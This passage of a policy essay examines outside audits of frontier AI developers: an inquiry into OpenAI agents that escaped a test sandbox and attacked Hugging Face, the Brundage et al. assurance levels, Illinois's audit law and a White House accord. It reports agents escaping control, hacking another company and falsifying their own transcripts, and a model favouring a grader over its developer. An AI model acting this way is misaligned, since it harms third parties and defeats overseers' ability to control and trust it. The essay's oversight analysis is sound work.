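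METR replies that without the inquiry, the public would have known much less and would have had to rely on OpenAI's explanation of why the agents attacked. Hugging Face could see an intruder in its own systems, but only OpenAI had the agents' reasoning. The investigators also received far more data than OpenAI had first offered, some of it because their checks had shown that the earlier data was inadequate. OpenAI invited them back twice, which it is unlikely to have done if it were trying to steer them towards a comfortable answer.

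This is a good defence of the inquiry's findings, because the investigators tested the records, described their doubts in detail and contradicted OpenAI on an important point. It does not cover what the inquiry left out. The lack of criticism of OpenAI's staff is not a sign that they acted well, because nobody had asked the investigators to examine that. The investigators also did not compare OpenAI's conduct with any standard, such as a law or the company's own safety rules. Brundage and colleagues' definition of an audit requires such a comparison, so under that definition this was an expert investigation rather than an audit.

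One advantage of studying this incident is that the agents were taking a hacking test, not a test of whether they would attack a real company, so they had less reason to fake good behaviour than a model that recognises a safety test. But an inquiry like this needs the company's agreement and can happen only after something has gone wrong.

### The October dismissals

The investigators thanked OpenAI's researchers for being forthcoming. On 1 October, five weeks after the investigators published, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls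 at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

In a post on X on 9 October, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan (2026) notes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company was not more specific.

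The researchers had denied wrongdoing in an open letter the day before. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said OpenAI had given him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company, and warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

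Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. A company may have good grounds to dismiss someone who passes secrets to an outside reviewer, even one it has invited in, since the invitation doesn't entitle the reviewer to everything the staff know. But OpenAI has not said publicly what the three shared or which rule they broke. If Korbak's account is accurate, his dismissal was linked to how he dealt with METR, but that doesn't establish that OpenAI was punishing him for what METR published.

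The dispute could weaken future reviews whichever account is true. The Hugging Face investigators relied on staff to explain how OpenAI had assembled its data, and staff who don't know what they may safely say will tell a reviewer less. A company could prevent much of this by agreeing in writing before a review what its employees may discuss, and by promising not to punish those who keep to the agreement. Longpre and colleagues asked for similar promises to protect outside testers, who have less to lose than employees.

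### The press, the law and California's lawsuit

Much of the press coverage on 26 August drew on OpenAI's report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed warnings, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* led with the discovery that the behaviour had begun in May. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) covered both reports and asked what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

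The incident showed legislators a gap in California's new law on frontier AI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. What the public learned from OpenAI and its invited reviewers therefore depended largely on what the company was willing to disclose.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face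 hack* (Boone, 2026).

The complaint probably takes some of its facts from the inquiry. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint puts around 1,200 agents on the message board and says about 700 went further. Wijk and colleagues had published the same figures in August. But the state's central argument does not depend on these figures. The complaint's opening paragraphs don't mention METR and rely instead on the warnings that OpenAI ignored or missed, its public assurances about safe testing, and its admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's own report had described several of those warnings, but the inquiry's terms had excluded the staff's response to them.

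OpenAI has cited the inquiry too. A spokesman told Boone that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, including publishing "detailed technical and independent reports". Publishing them is fair evidence of openness about the agents' behaviour, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate and its promises misleading, because the investigators examined neither the safeguards nor the promises.

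The state and the researchers also had very different access. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the complaint is accurate, three invited researchers with no legal powers saw far more of the agents' records than a state government with subpoenas did. The most likely reason is that nobody risked a penalty by answering the researchers' questions. OpenAI (2026) had announced their work as an assessment of "model behavior", and the researchers wanted to know why agents had joined the attack, how the agents had cooperated and whether they had tried to hide it.

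To assign responsibility, an investigator would need to know who decided on 27 June to let the test continue, who approved its return on 7 July, what they knew at the time and whether they followed OpenAI's own rules. The agents' transcripts can't show most of that. The investigator would need internal messages, the power to question staff and the freedom to publish without the company's edits, and the company would need a fair chance to reply. Staff would probably speak less freely if their words could lead to a penalty for them or their employer. California can seek this evidence through the courts, but its allegations are still untested.

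## A proposed scale of confidence for audits of AI companies

Readers of METR's reports had to judge for themselves how far to trust findings that depended on what each company had agreed to show. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a common scale for making that judgment. Its four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, indicate how much confidence an audit provides, not how safe the company is.

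The lead author, Miles Brundage, used to run policy research at OpenAI. That same month he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits of the leading AI companies, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute was "not trying to be the auditors exactly", although it planned some pilots. The proposal has 48 authors, who don't all endorse every claim in it. Several work for organisations that examine AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

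### Which risks the audits would cover

The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. It leaves out what the authors call structural risks, including the gradual loss of human skills and economic transformation in general, so job losses caused by AI are outside its scope. The authors didn't design the scale for such risks, though they don't oppose auditing for them.

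The proposal covers discrimination only marginally. Biased outputs count as unintended behaviour if they are serious enough to risk large-scale harm, as they might be in a model that thousands of employers used to rank applicants. But the proposal applies to companies that develop frontier models, not to those that only build products on them, so it would not reach most of the employers and vendors that New York's law is meant to cover.

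Consumer harm is partly included. The paper's examples include false medical information, deleted files, fraud and stolen user data. Its list covered all of the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as incidents with Waymo's driverless cars, and those that did no very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book. A small loss to one customer would probably be excluded as too minor.

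### Why the authors would audit the company

An auditor who examines only one part of a company can draw the wrong conclusion about the whole, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". For example, the company may loosen a filter or add a tool after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm inside a program that chains many steps together. The company may also protect its public product well but its stored models badly. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run it without the company's filters. At least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen.

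The lead auditor would therefore examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Unexplained computing time in the hardware records could mean that the company has trained a model without telling the auditor. Interviews may reveal that staff ignore a policy that seems sound as written.

The Hugging Face attack supports the argument because an audit of only OpenAI's public products would not have covered the unreleased model responsible for most of the attack.

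### The four levels

An AAL-1 audit ("limited assurance") examines one system over a few weeks or months. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and turn off some filters, but relies heavily on the company's statements for everything else. The audit could not withstand deliberate deception. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. The authors acknowledge that some other professions would not count this as an audit.

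An AAL-2 audit ("moderate assurance") takes months and extends to the company's practices. The auditors see samples of training and testing logs, full safety cases and records of past incidents, and they interview staff in several departments. They repeat some of the company's tests and check that customers get the same model the auditors examined. This can expose carelessness or cherry-picked results, but the auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. They might conclude that the company's test results are reproducible and that it followed its own release procedure. The proposal equates this level with accountants' "reasonable assurance", which the European Union requires from platforms' auditors.

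At AAL-3 ("high assurance"), the lead auditor serves for several years and may examine any system, decision or safety-related message. Automated monitoring flags changes, and someone other than the company pays the auditors. The auditors could conclude that the company has not secretly carried out a training run above an agreed size. They would catch most concealment, but might miss it if the company had tampered with the monitoring.

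AAL-4 ("very high assurance") is meant to withstand a company that takes every opportunity to cheat. Several independently chosen teams inspect sites at short notice, offer rewards to whistleblowers and destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering. They could determine whether a company was keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it was trying to evade them. The paper suggests that such audits could one day verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

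Suppose a company claims that its model's weights are protected against theft. This example is not in the paper, but the paper's descriptions of the levels imply roughly the following.

| Level | Main evidence | Possible conclusion | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Written statements, an outline of the safeguards, a few interviews | The company describes sensible protections, and the auditor saw nothing that contradicts this | Whether the protections exist and work |
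| AAL-2 | Security documents, incident records, staff interviews, tests of some controls | The controls tested work, and staff follow the policy in those areas | Copies kept elsewhere, such as in a customer's data centre; a theft the company has hidden |
| AAL-3 | Access to every known copy, continuous logs, repeated attempts to break in | All known copies are protected, and the auditor would notice most lapses | Falsified logs, compromised hardware |
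| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, rewards for reporting theft | The protection is real even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors | A method of attack that nobody has thought of |

The auditor would first have to ask which attackers the model weights are protected against. A company might be able to keep out ordinary criminals but not a foreign intelligence service. If the claim doesn't specify the attacker, a higher level on the scale only gives readers more confidence in a vague statement.

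### What is feasible now

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk one of the first AAL-1 audits. METR's later reviews are harder to place on the scale. For example, the Hugging Face investigators saw far more internal records than AAL-1 calls for, but those records covered only one incident.

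The January paper projected that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be feasible in 2027 if investment began soon. At the top levels, auditors must be confident that they have missed nothing important, which is hard when an employee could carry a model's weights out on a USB stick. They must also notice changes as they happen and have access to the information that companies most want to keep secret.

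One remedy is to account for all of a company's computing power, so that a hidden training run would leave a gap in the records. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which mathematically proves a statement about data without revealing the data, but this still takes too much computation to be practical at this scale.

The levels were designed mainly around deception by companies, but models may deceive auditors too. In January, the authors thought sophisticated deception by models was at least a few months away. By July, OpenAI's agents were falsifying parts of their own transcripts, though the known cases were crude. An AAL-2 auditor who relies on samples of such transcripts would now have to check them against another source.

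Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants auditors to examine models during training as well. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises Apollo's argument that a model may begin to scheme partway through training and hide this before the final version. In one scenario, Apollo found that a late training version of an OpenAI model followed the grader's preferences over its developer's 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. This is a good reason to test several versions, but it doesn't show that scheming becomes hidden before release, since the tendency was stronger in the later version.

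### The industry's three functions

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, takes a more limited view of what outsiders are for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives them three functions:

- **Confirmation:** assessors check the developer's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or examining how it reasoned from results to a conclusion about safety.
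- **Robustness:** assessors apply methods of their own, including attempts to get around the safeguards.
- **Supplementation:** assessors provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for instance on biological weapons.

These functions describe what an assessor does, while the assurance levels describe how much readers can rely on the result. Two teams might both do confirmation work, one by reading a summary of the developer's tests and the other by rerunning them. Rerunning the tests can reveal coding errors or results that depend on the exact wording of a question. Supplementation is hardly an audit, because outsiders are mainly helping the developer do its own assessment.

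The main disagreement is over who makes the decisions about outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum recommends them "where appropriate" and describes developers as choosing their timing and depth. It says they complement internal processes but don't replace them. Its report excludes wider AI auditing and checks on legal compliance. Brundage and colleagues agree that internal work remains necessary, but they want auditors to choose their own methods and follow a problem beyond the original scope. The industry's approach could produce useful safety research, but it offers little to accountability advocates because a developer breaks no rule by deciding that an assessment isn't appropriate.

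### Cost, expertise and standards

The paper estimates, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. It argues that companies can limit the expense by using lower levels where a mistaken audit would do less harm, and that automation may make audits cheaper. It also concedes that careful developers could lose ground to competitors that skip audits, which is one reason it calls for the whole industry to take part. Governments could encourage this by requiring audits of the AI they buy.

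Expertise may be harder to obtain than money. The proposal would let lead auditors hire specialists from several organisations, and would train academics to join them. But many experts own shares in AI companies. Lead auditors could hold no direct stake in the company they audit, while other team members would only have to disclose theirs. This is a reasonable compromise while experts are scarce, but a specialist with a stake could still influence an audit's most important finding.

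Having so few frontier developers also makes it hard for an auditor to avoid depending on one client. In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees can raise doubts about the firm's independence. The authors wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to companies paying their own auditors. Brundage has since suggested a shared industry fund, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, but accepts free use of several companies' models.

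Auditors also lack agreed standards to judge companies by. The paper acknowledges this, and notes that existing laws often require a company to have a safety policy but specify little about what it must contain. It proposes an oversight body modelled on the one that inspects American financial auditors, with power to withdraw an auditor's credentials. Until there are agreed standards, an auditor could be highly confident that a company follows a policy that is too weak.

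Another gap, identified in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), is that no existing proposal would audit how well the people involved understand their systems. An AAL-2 auditor might confirm every document in a safety case without learning that nobody at the company could explain why the model behaves as it does.

### Secrecy and the first pilots

Under the proposal, a company's board would see the full audit report and the public would usually see a summary. The auditor would confirm that the summary was fair, and an arbitrator could settle disputes over what was cut. The auditor would work in secure facilities that protect both the company's secrets and the auditor's test questions.

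In August 2026, AVERI tried one such arrangement, testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. An outsider who tests a model on the company's servers normally has to send it the questions, which the company could then use in training. In the pilot, both sides put their encrypted material into a sealed part of a computer in Google's cloud and approved the code that would run there. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that Google couldn't see the questions and the evaluator couldn't see the model's weights. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 trial of its software that used only public material, including GPT-2,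 an old model.

The pilot was therefore a real but narrow advance. MINT Research reports that the parties couldn't inspect all the code, and that Google's own services helped verify that the sealed computer was secure. The model was small enough to run on a single chip. AVERI had no access to the model's internals and gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The method protects test questions well, but it provides none of the evidence about staff and decisions that AAL-2 requires. This use of it also gave the public nothing they could use to hold Google to account.

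Other companies have begun to bring auditors inside. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators in frontier companies, with access similar to that of internal risk teams and a right to publish. Brundage and colleagues had listed embedded auditors as one way to monitor a company continuously, as regulators do at large banks and American nuclear plants. But Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that working alongside employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The proposal's limits on shareholdings and job changes would do little to prevent this, since an auditor with no financial interest can still grow reluctant to criticise colleagues.

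Amodei would also let Anthropic remove sensitive or proprietary information from the evaluators' reports, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Edwards expects commercial and political motives to influence the cuts. Sam Altman promised evaluators the same access as OpenAI's employees. The company signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise.

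Secrecy makes false confidence more likely, because the public can't check what a summary leaves out. Under the proposal, every report should state its scope, its assurance level and the conditions under which its conclusions hold. The conclusions should lapse when those conditions change. This would help careful readers, but a company could still advertise an AAL-1 audit without mentioning how much the auditor took on trust.

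### Could the scale express confidence in a fairness finding?

The scale could express confidence in a measurement of fairness, but not in the choice of measure. Even an AAL-4 audit of COMPAS would not have settled the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe, because both already had correct figures. A fairness report would need to state the measure, who chose it, and the level of assurance for the figures.

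The levels would also need different contents for fairness audits, because a fairness auditor usually needs records of what happened to people, along with their race and sex, more than access to a model's weights. If most applicants in New York haven't stated their race, the auditor can't get that information by spending more time at the software company. Better access also can't make a small sample larger, so the audit report should give the margin of error separately.

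Safety findings also depend on a chosen standard, since someone must decide how much risk is acceptable. But hardly anyone objects to making model weights harder to steal, whereas making COMPAS fairer on one measure could make it less fair on another. More evidence is therefore more likely to settle a dispute about security than one about fairness. In Amsterdam, even complete confidence in Smart Check's error rates would not have answered the welfare recipients' objections about privacy and democratic control.

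## Illinois's compulsory audits and the White House accord

Illinois is the first American state to require yearly audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, Senate Bill 315, on 6 July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. The state can enforce the law, but the auditors will mostly check whether a company keeps to its own rules. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors to check whether their safety controls work. Nobody can enforce the accord, but in December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month.

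### Who needs an audit, and for which risks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. That many operations would take about 39 days on 30,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. Only a "large frontier developer", whose revenue combined with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must hire an auditor. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold little could train an equally capable model without an audit. It would still have to publish a short report on the model and tell the state about serious incidents.

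The law is about "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
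- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

California uses the same measure, while New York's law sets the number of casualties at 100 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Many serious harms fall outside this definition. If a chatbot encouraged 60 people to injure themselves in 60 separate conversations, there would be no single incident, and the chatbot would have done none of the three things on the list.

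The Illinois auditor also has no duty to look for discrimination. Suppose thousands of employers use the same model to rank job applicants, and it ranks Black applicants below equally qualified white ones, costing the Black applicants more than $1 billion in wages. The loss is large enough to qualify, but unfair ranking is not on the law's list. Other laws against discrimination still apply to the developer and the employers.

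### What the auditor checks

From 2028, a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from models its own staff use. California and New York also require such frameworks, so the audit is Illinois's main addition.

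The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the law that contains these duties. The same section requires reports on new models and, normally every three months, summaries of the risks from internal use. It also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit doesn't cover the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

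The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The law doesn't mention interviews, which the AI auditor Maurice Chiodo considers more important than materials. A developer could hardly refuse every interview, because the auditor has to assess whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. But it could argue about how many are necessary.

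Staff who talk to an auditor may also be unsure whether they are protected. The Act's whistleblower section protects safety employees who report dangers or violations to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't list auditors or outside evaluators as recipients of these reports. If Korbak is right that OpenAI dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, this section would not clearly have protected him, though other whistleblower laws might have.

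The auditor must state in the report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The lead auditor signs the report, which also discloses the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest.

The Illinois General Assembly did not define "substantially complied". Unlike the European Union's platform auditors, who give a negative overall opinion for a single breach, Illinois auditors can disregard trivial lapses, which should make their verdicts more informative. But each auditor must decide which lapses are trivial, and is paid by the company that committed them. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define "internal controls" either. A thorough auditor could test whether safety staff can actually stop a release, while another could just confirm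 that the company has given somebody the job.

### Redactions and penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency. The developer may redact information where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

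A developer therefore can't lawfully cut a finding just because it is embarrassing. But the developer makes the cuts, and according to DLA Piper no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The law exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public-records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps in a lawsuit. The auditor doesn't formally approve the cuts, and the law gives it no right to comment on them publicly, the way the Hugging Face investigators did.

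A developer that skips the audit, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The European Union's maximum fine for online platforms, 6% of annual revenue, would be at least $30 million for a company of that size. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, so people harmed by a violation can't use it to claim damages.

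A developer faces no penalty for an unfavorable audit report alone and doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. But the attorney general could use the report as the basis for a lawsuit, since breaking the framework is itself a violation. New York City's hiring law doesn't give accountability advocates this route to enforcement.

### How a dangerous model could pass

The law requires the framework to describe how the developer sets its danger thresholds, but sets no minimum for them. Suppose a developer's framework calls for extra safeguards only if a model at least triples the share of untrained volunteers who can complete laboratory tasks needed to make a pathogen. In the developer's trial, 10 of 100 volunteers succeed using an ordinary web search, and 25 of 100 succeed with the model's help. The model multiplies the share by 2.5, so the developer releases it without extra safeguards.

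An auditor would conclude that the company had substantially complied, because it had published its threshold, run the test, reviewed the result before release and summarised it for the public. Yet the model more than doubled the number of untrained people who could do the work. It may help biology graduates even more, but the framework didn't require the company to test them.

Suppose a stricter rival promises extra safeguards whenever a model doubles the share, then releases an equally dangerous model without them. Only the rival has broken its own framework and could be fined, so the law gives developers a reason to promise less.

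Some provisions discourage weak thresholds. The framework is public, so critics can compare one company's thresholds with another's, and the developer must explain how it incorporates national and international standards. An auditor might also criticise a weak threshold, but the law calls for recommendations on complying with its requirements, which a weak threshold already meets. The standard for DNA software had the same weakness.

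### Verified compliance as a first step

Supporters cared more about stopping companies from breaking their promises unnoticed. Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, says in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks* that it "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure". The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) similarly describes a shift from transparency to verification. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that advocates regarded the bill as only a first step.

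The Hugging Face attack supports their case. OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the attack, but the terms of the outside inquiry excluded their response to those warnings. An Illinois auditor would find it harder to accept such terms, because the framework has to cover incidents and the internal use of models, and the auditor has to check whether the company followed it. If OpenAI's written rules had required staff to stop a test after an agent got onto the internet without permission, an auditor would have had to report that staff let the test continue.

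The law would help less if OpenAI had no such rule. It is also doubtful that the company would have had to report the attack to Illinois as it happened. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" under the law involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The other kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, but this counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents' falsified transcripts might have qualified, but OpenAI could have argued that they didn't.

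A first step is also less useful if no further steps follow. New York City has enforced its bias-audit law since 2023 but still sets no limit on unequal results. Illinois has at least planned for revision. From January 2029, its emergency management agency must publish a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to the law. The agency could use the first audits to propose minimum thresholds, although it will have little evidence to work with if the companies have redacted the most useful parts.

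The bill met little opposition in the legislature, with votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of it. They may be confident in their safety practices, or they may expect the audits to require little beyond what they already do. A single set of rules also suits companies that would otherwise face a different law in each state, and Capitol News Illinois reports that industry lobbyists had urged lawmakers to follow the New York and California laws.

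### Who will do the audits

In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) presents the complaint that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier model. The law doesn't assign any official to write one or to approve auditors.

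A large firm can pass the competence test fairly easily. An auditor must have shown that it can do the work, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could hire a few such specialists and bid for the contract. Accounting firms did most of the first audits under the Digital Services Act, and they mainly checked procedures.

Smaller safety organisations have more of the expertise but may not qualify as independent. The law forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. METR takes no payment from AI companies but has accepted free use of their models, and the law doesn't specify whether that counts as a financial interest. The law also bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but unlike the EU, it has no specific rule against hiring an auditor that sold the company related services in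 the previous year. A firm that helped write a developer's framework might therefore argue that it could audit the developer's compliance with that framework.

Even so, the lack of an auditing profession is a poor reason to delay the law, because few firms will train auditors whom nobody has to hire. Britain's compulsory company audits began long before today's accounting standards existed. Illinois has left almost 18 months between the signing and the first audits, and Levi and colleagues suggest that developers use the time to try out an audit before the law requires one.

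Other bodies are starting to fill the gap. The American accountants' institute and a company called AIUC now offer a combined examination of a firm's security controls and its AI agents, with new tests every quarter. The examination brings accountants and technical testers together, but it isn't designed for the risk that a model will help someone make a weapon. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to audit large developers. It also describes a Virginia law that requires officials to study the same idea.

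The first Illinois audits will probably vary a lot in quality, as New York City's hiring audits did. Companies may then treat the least demanding audit as the accepted practice.

### The White House accord

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name President Trump now uses for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments:

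- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats.
- **An internal team.** It checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider also assesses whether the controls are working.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee this work and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

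Asking whether a company's controls work, as the external auditor does, is better than asking whether the company followed its framework, as an Illinois auditor does. In the example above, the external auditor could object that the company had released a model that more than doubled untrained people's success, but the Illinois auditor could not.

But the accord does little to ensure that anyone asks the question seriously. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by hiring a demanding evaluator with wide access or by hiring the firm that designed its controls. Desai's objection holds, although her firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them.

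Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord raises the possibility of eventually turning its measures into law, but for now it creates no legal duties.

| | Illinois law | White House accord |
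|---|---|---|
| Companies | Every large frontier developer | Six signatories |
| Auditor's main question | Did the developer substantially comply with the law, including its own framework? | Are the safety controls working? |
| Independence | No financial interest in each other; fee may not depend on the result | Required but not defined |
| Who receives the report | The public and the state, with redactions | A committee of the company's board |
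| Penalty for having no audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None |
| Start | 2028 | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

The accord originally had no deadlines. A federal task force agreed some with the companies on 3 December. The task force had adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The accord is still nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Each company has promised to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each has also promised to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by then.

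The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards those auditors will apply are due. That could be useful if the auditors can criticise the drafts, but the companies still write the standards. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, and none of the reported terms would stop it from counting one of them as its auditor.

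A voluntary promise can still have some legal effect. California is suing OpenAI partly over its public assurances about safe testing. From January 2027, Illinois will also forbid materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claimed an outside auditor had found its controls effective could in principle be fined there. Proving that a company had lied about its auditor's independence would be much harder, because the accord gives the word no fixed meaning.

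The accord also can't substitute for the Illinois audits. Illinois will let developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own Act, but only if the federal rules require equivalent independent audits. The accord doesn't meet that condition because it is a pledge that companies may abandon. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, according to Levi and colleagues, so companies may still press for a federal rule to replace the Illinois one.

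### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a more ambitious proposal in an essay on 12 September, two and a half weeks before he signed the accord. He urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He also wanted to place outside evaluators in frontier companies, where they would help to prove that the slowdown was real.

That is a claim about what a company has not done, and a yearly visit can't establish it, because the company could train a stronger model between visits. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, auditors can rule out a secret training run only at the third of the four levels. Amodei's evaluators would therefore need to follow the company's use of computing power throughout the year. The same access would help with safety problems that develop quickly. OpenAI's agents, for example, went from using an improvised message board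 to breaking into another company in less than two months.

Like Edwards, Chiodo worries that the company's culture would capture such evaluators. He told Krywko that they would get a badge and a desk and go for drinks on Friday nights, until the employees became "almost your friends". But he also wants auditors to have access to people, and it is hard to provide that without some friendships forming. Companies could reduce the risk by replacing evaluators regularly and having colleagues who had never worked on site write the final report. New evaluators would need time to learn how the company works, though, and there are few experts to rotate.

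The other main objection is that Anthropic would have the right to redact legally privileged, sensitive and proprietary information from the evaluators' reports. Chiodo thinks that a company which reserves a right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, because a report that explained how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. Illinois allows redactions for the same reason.

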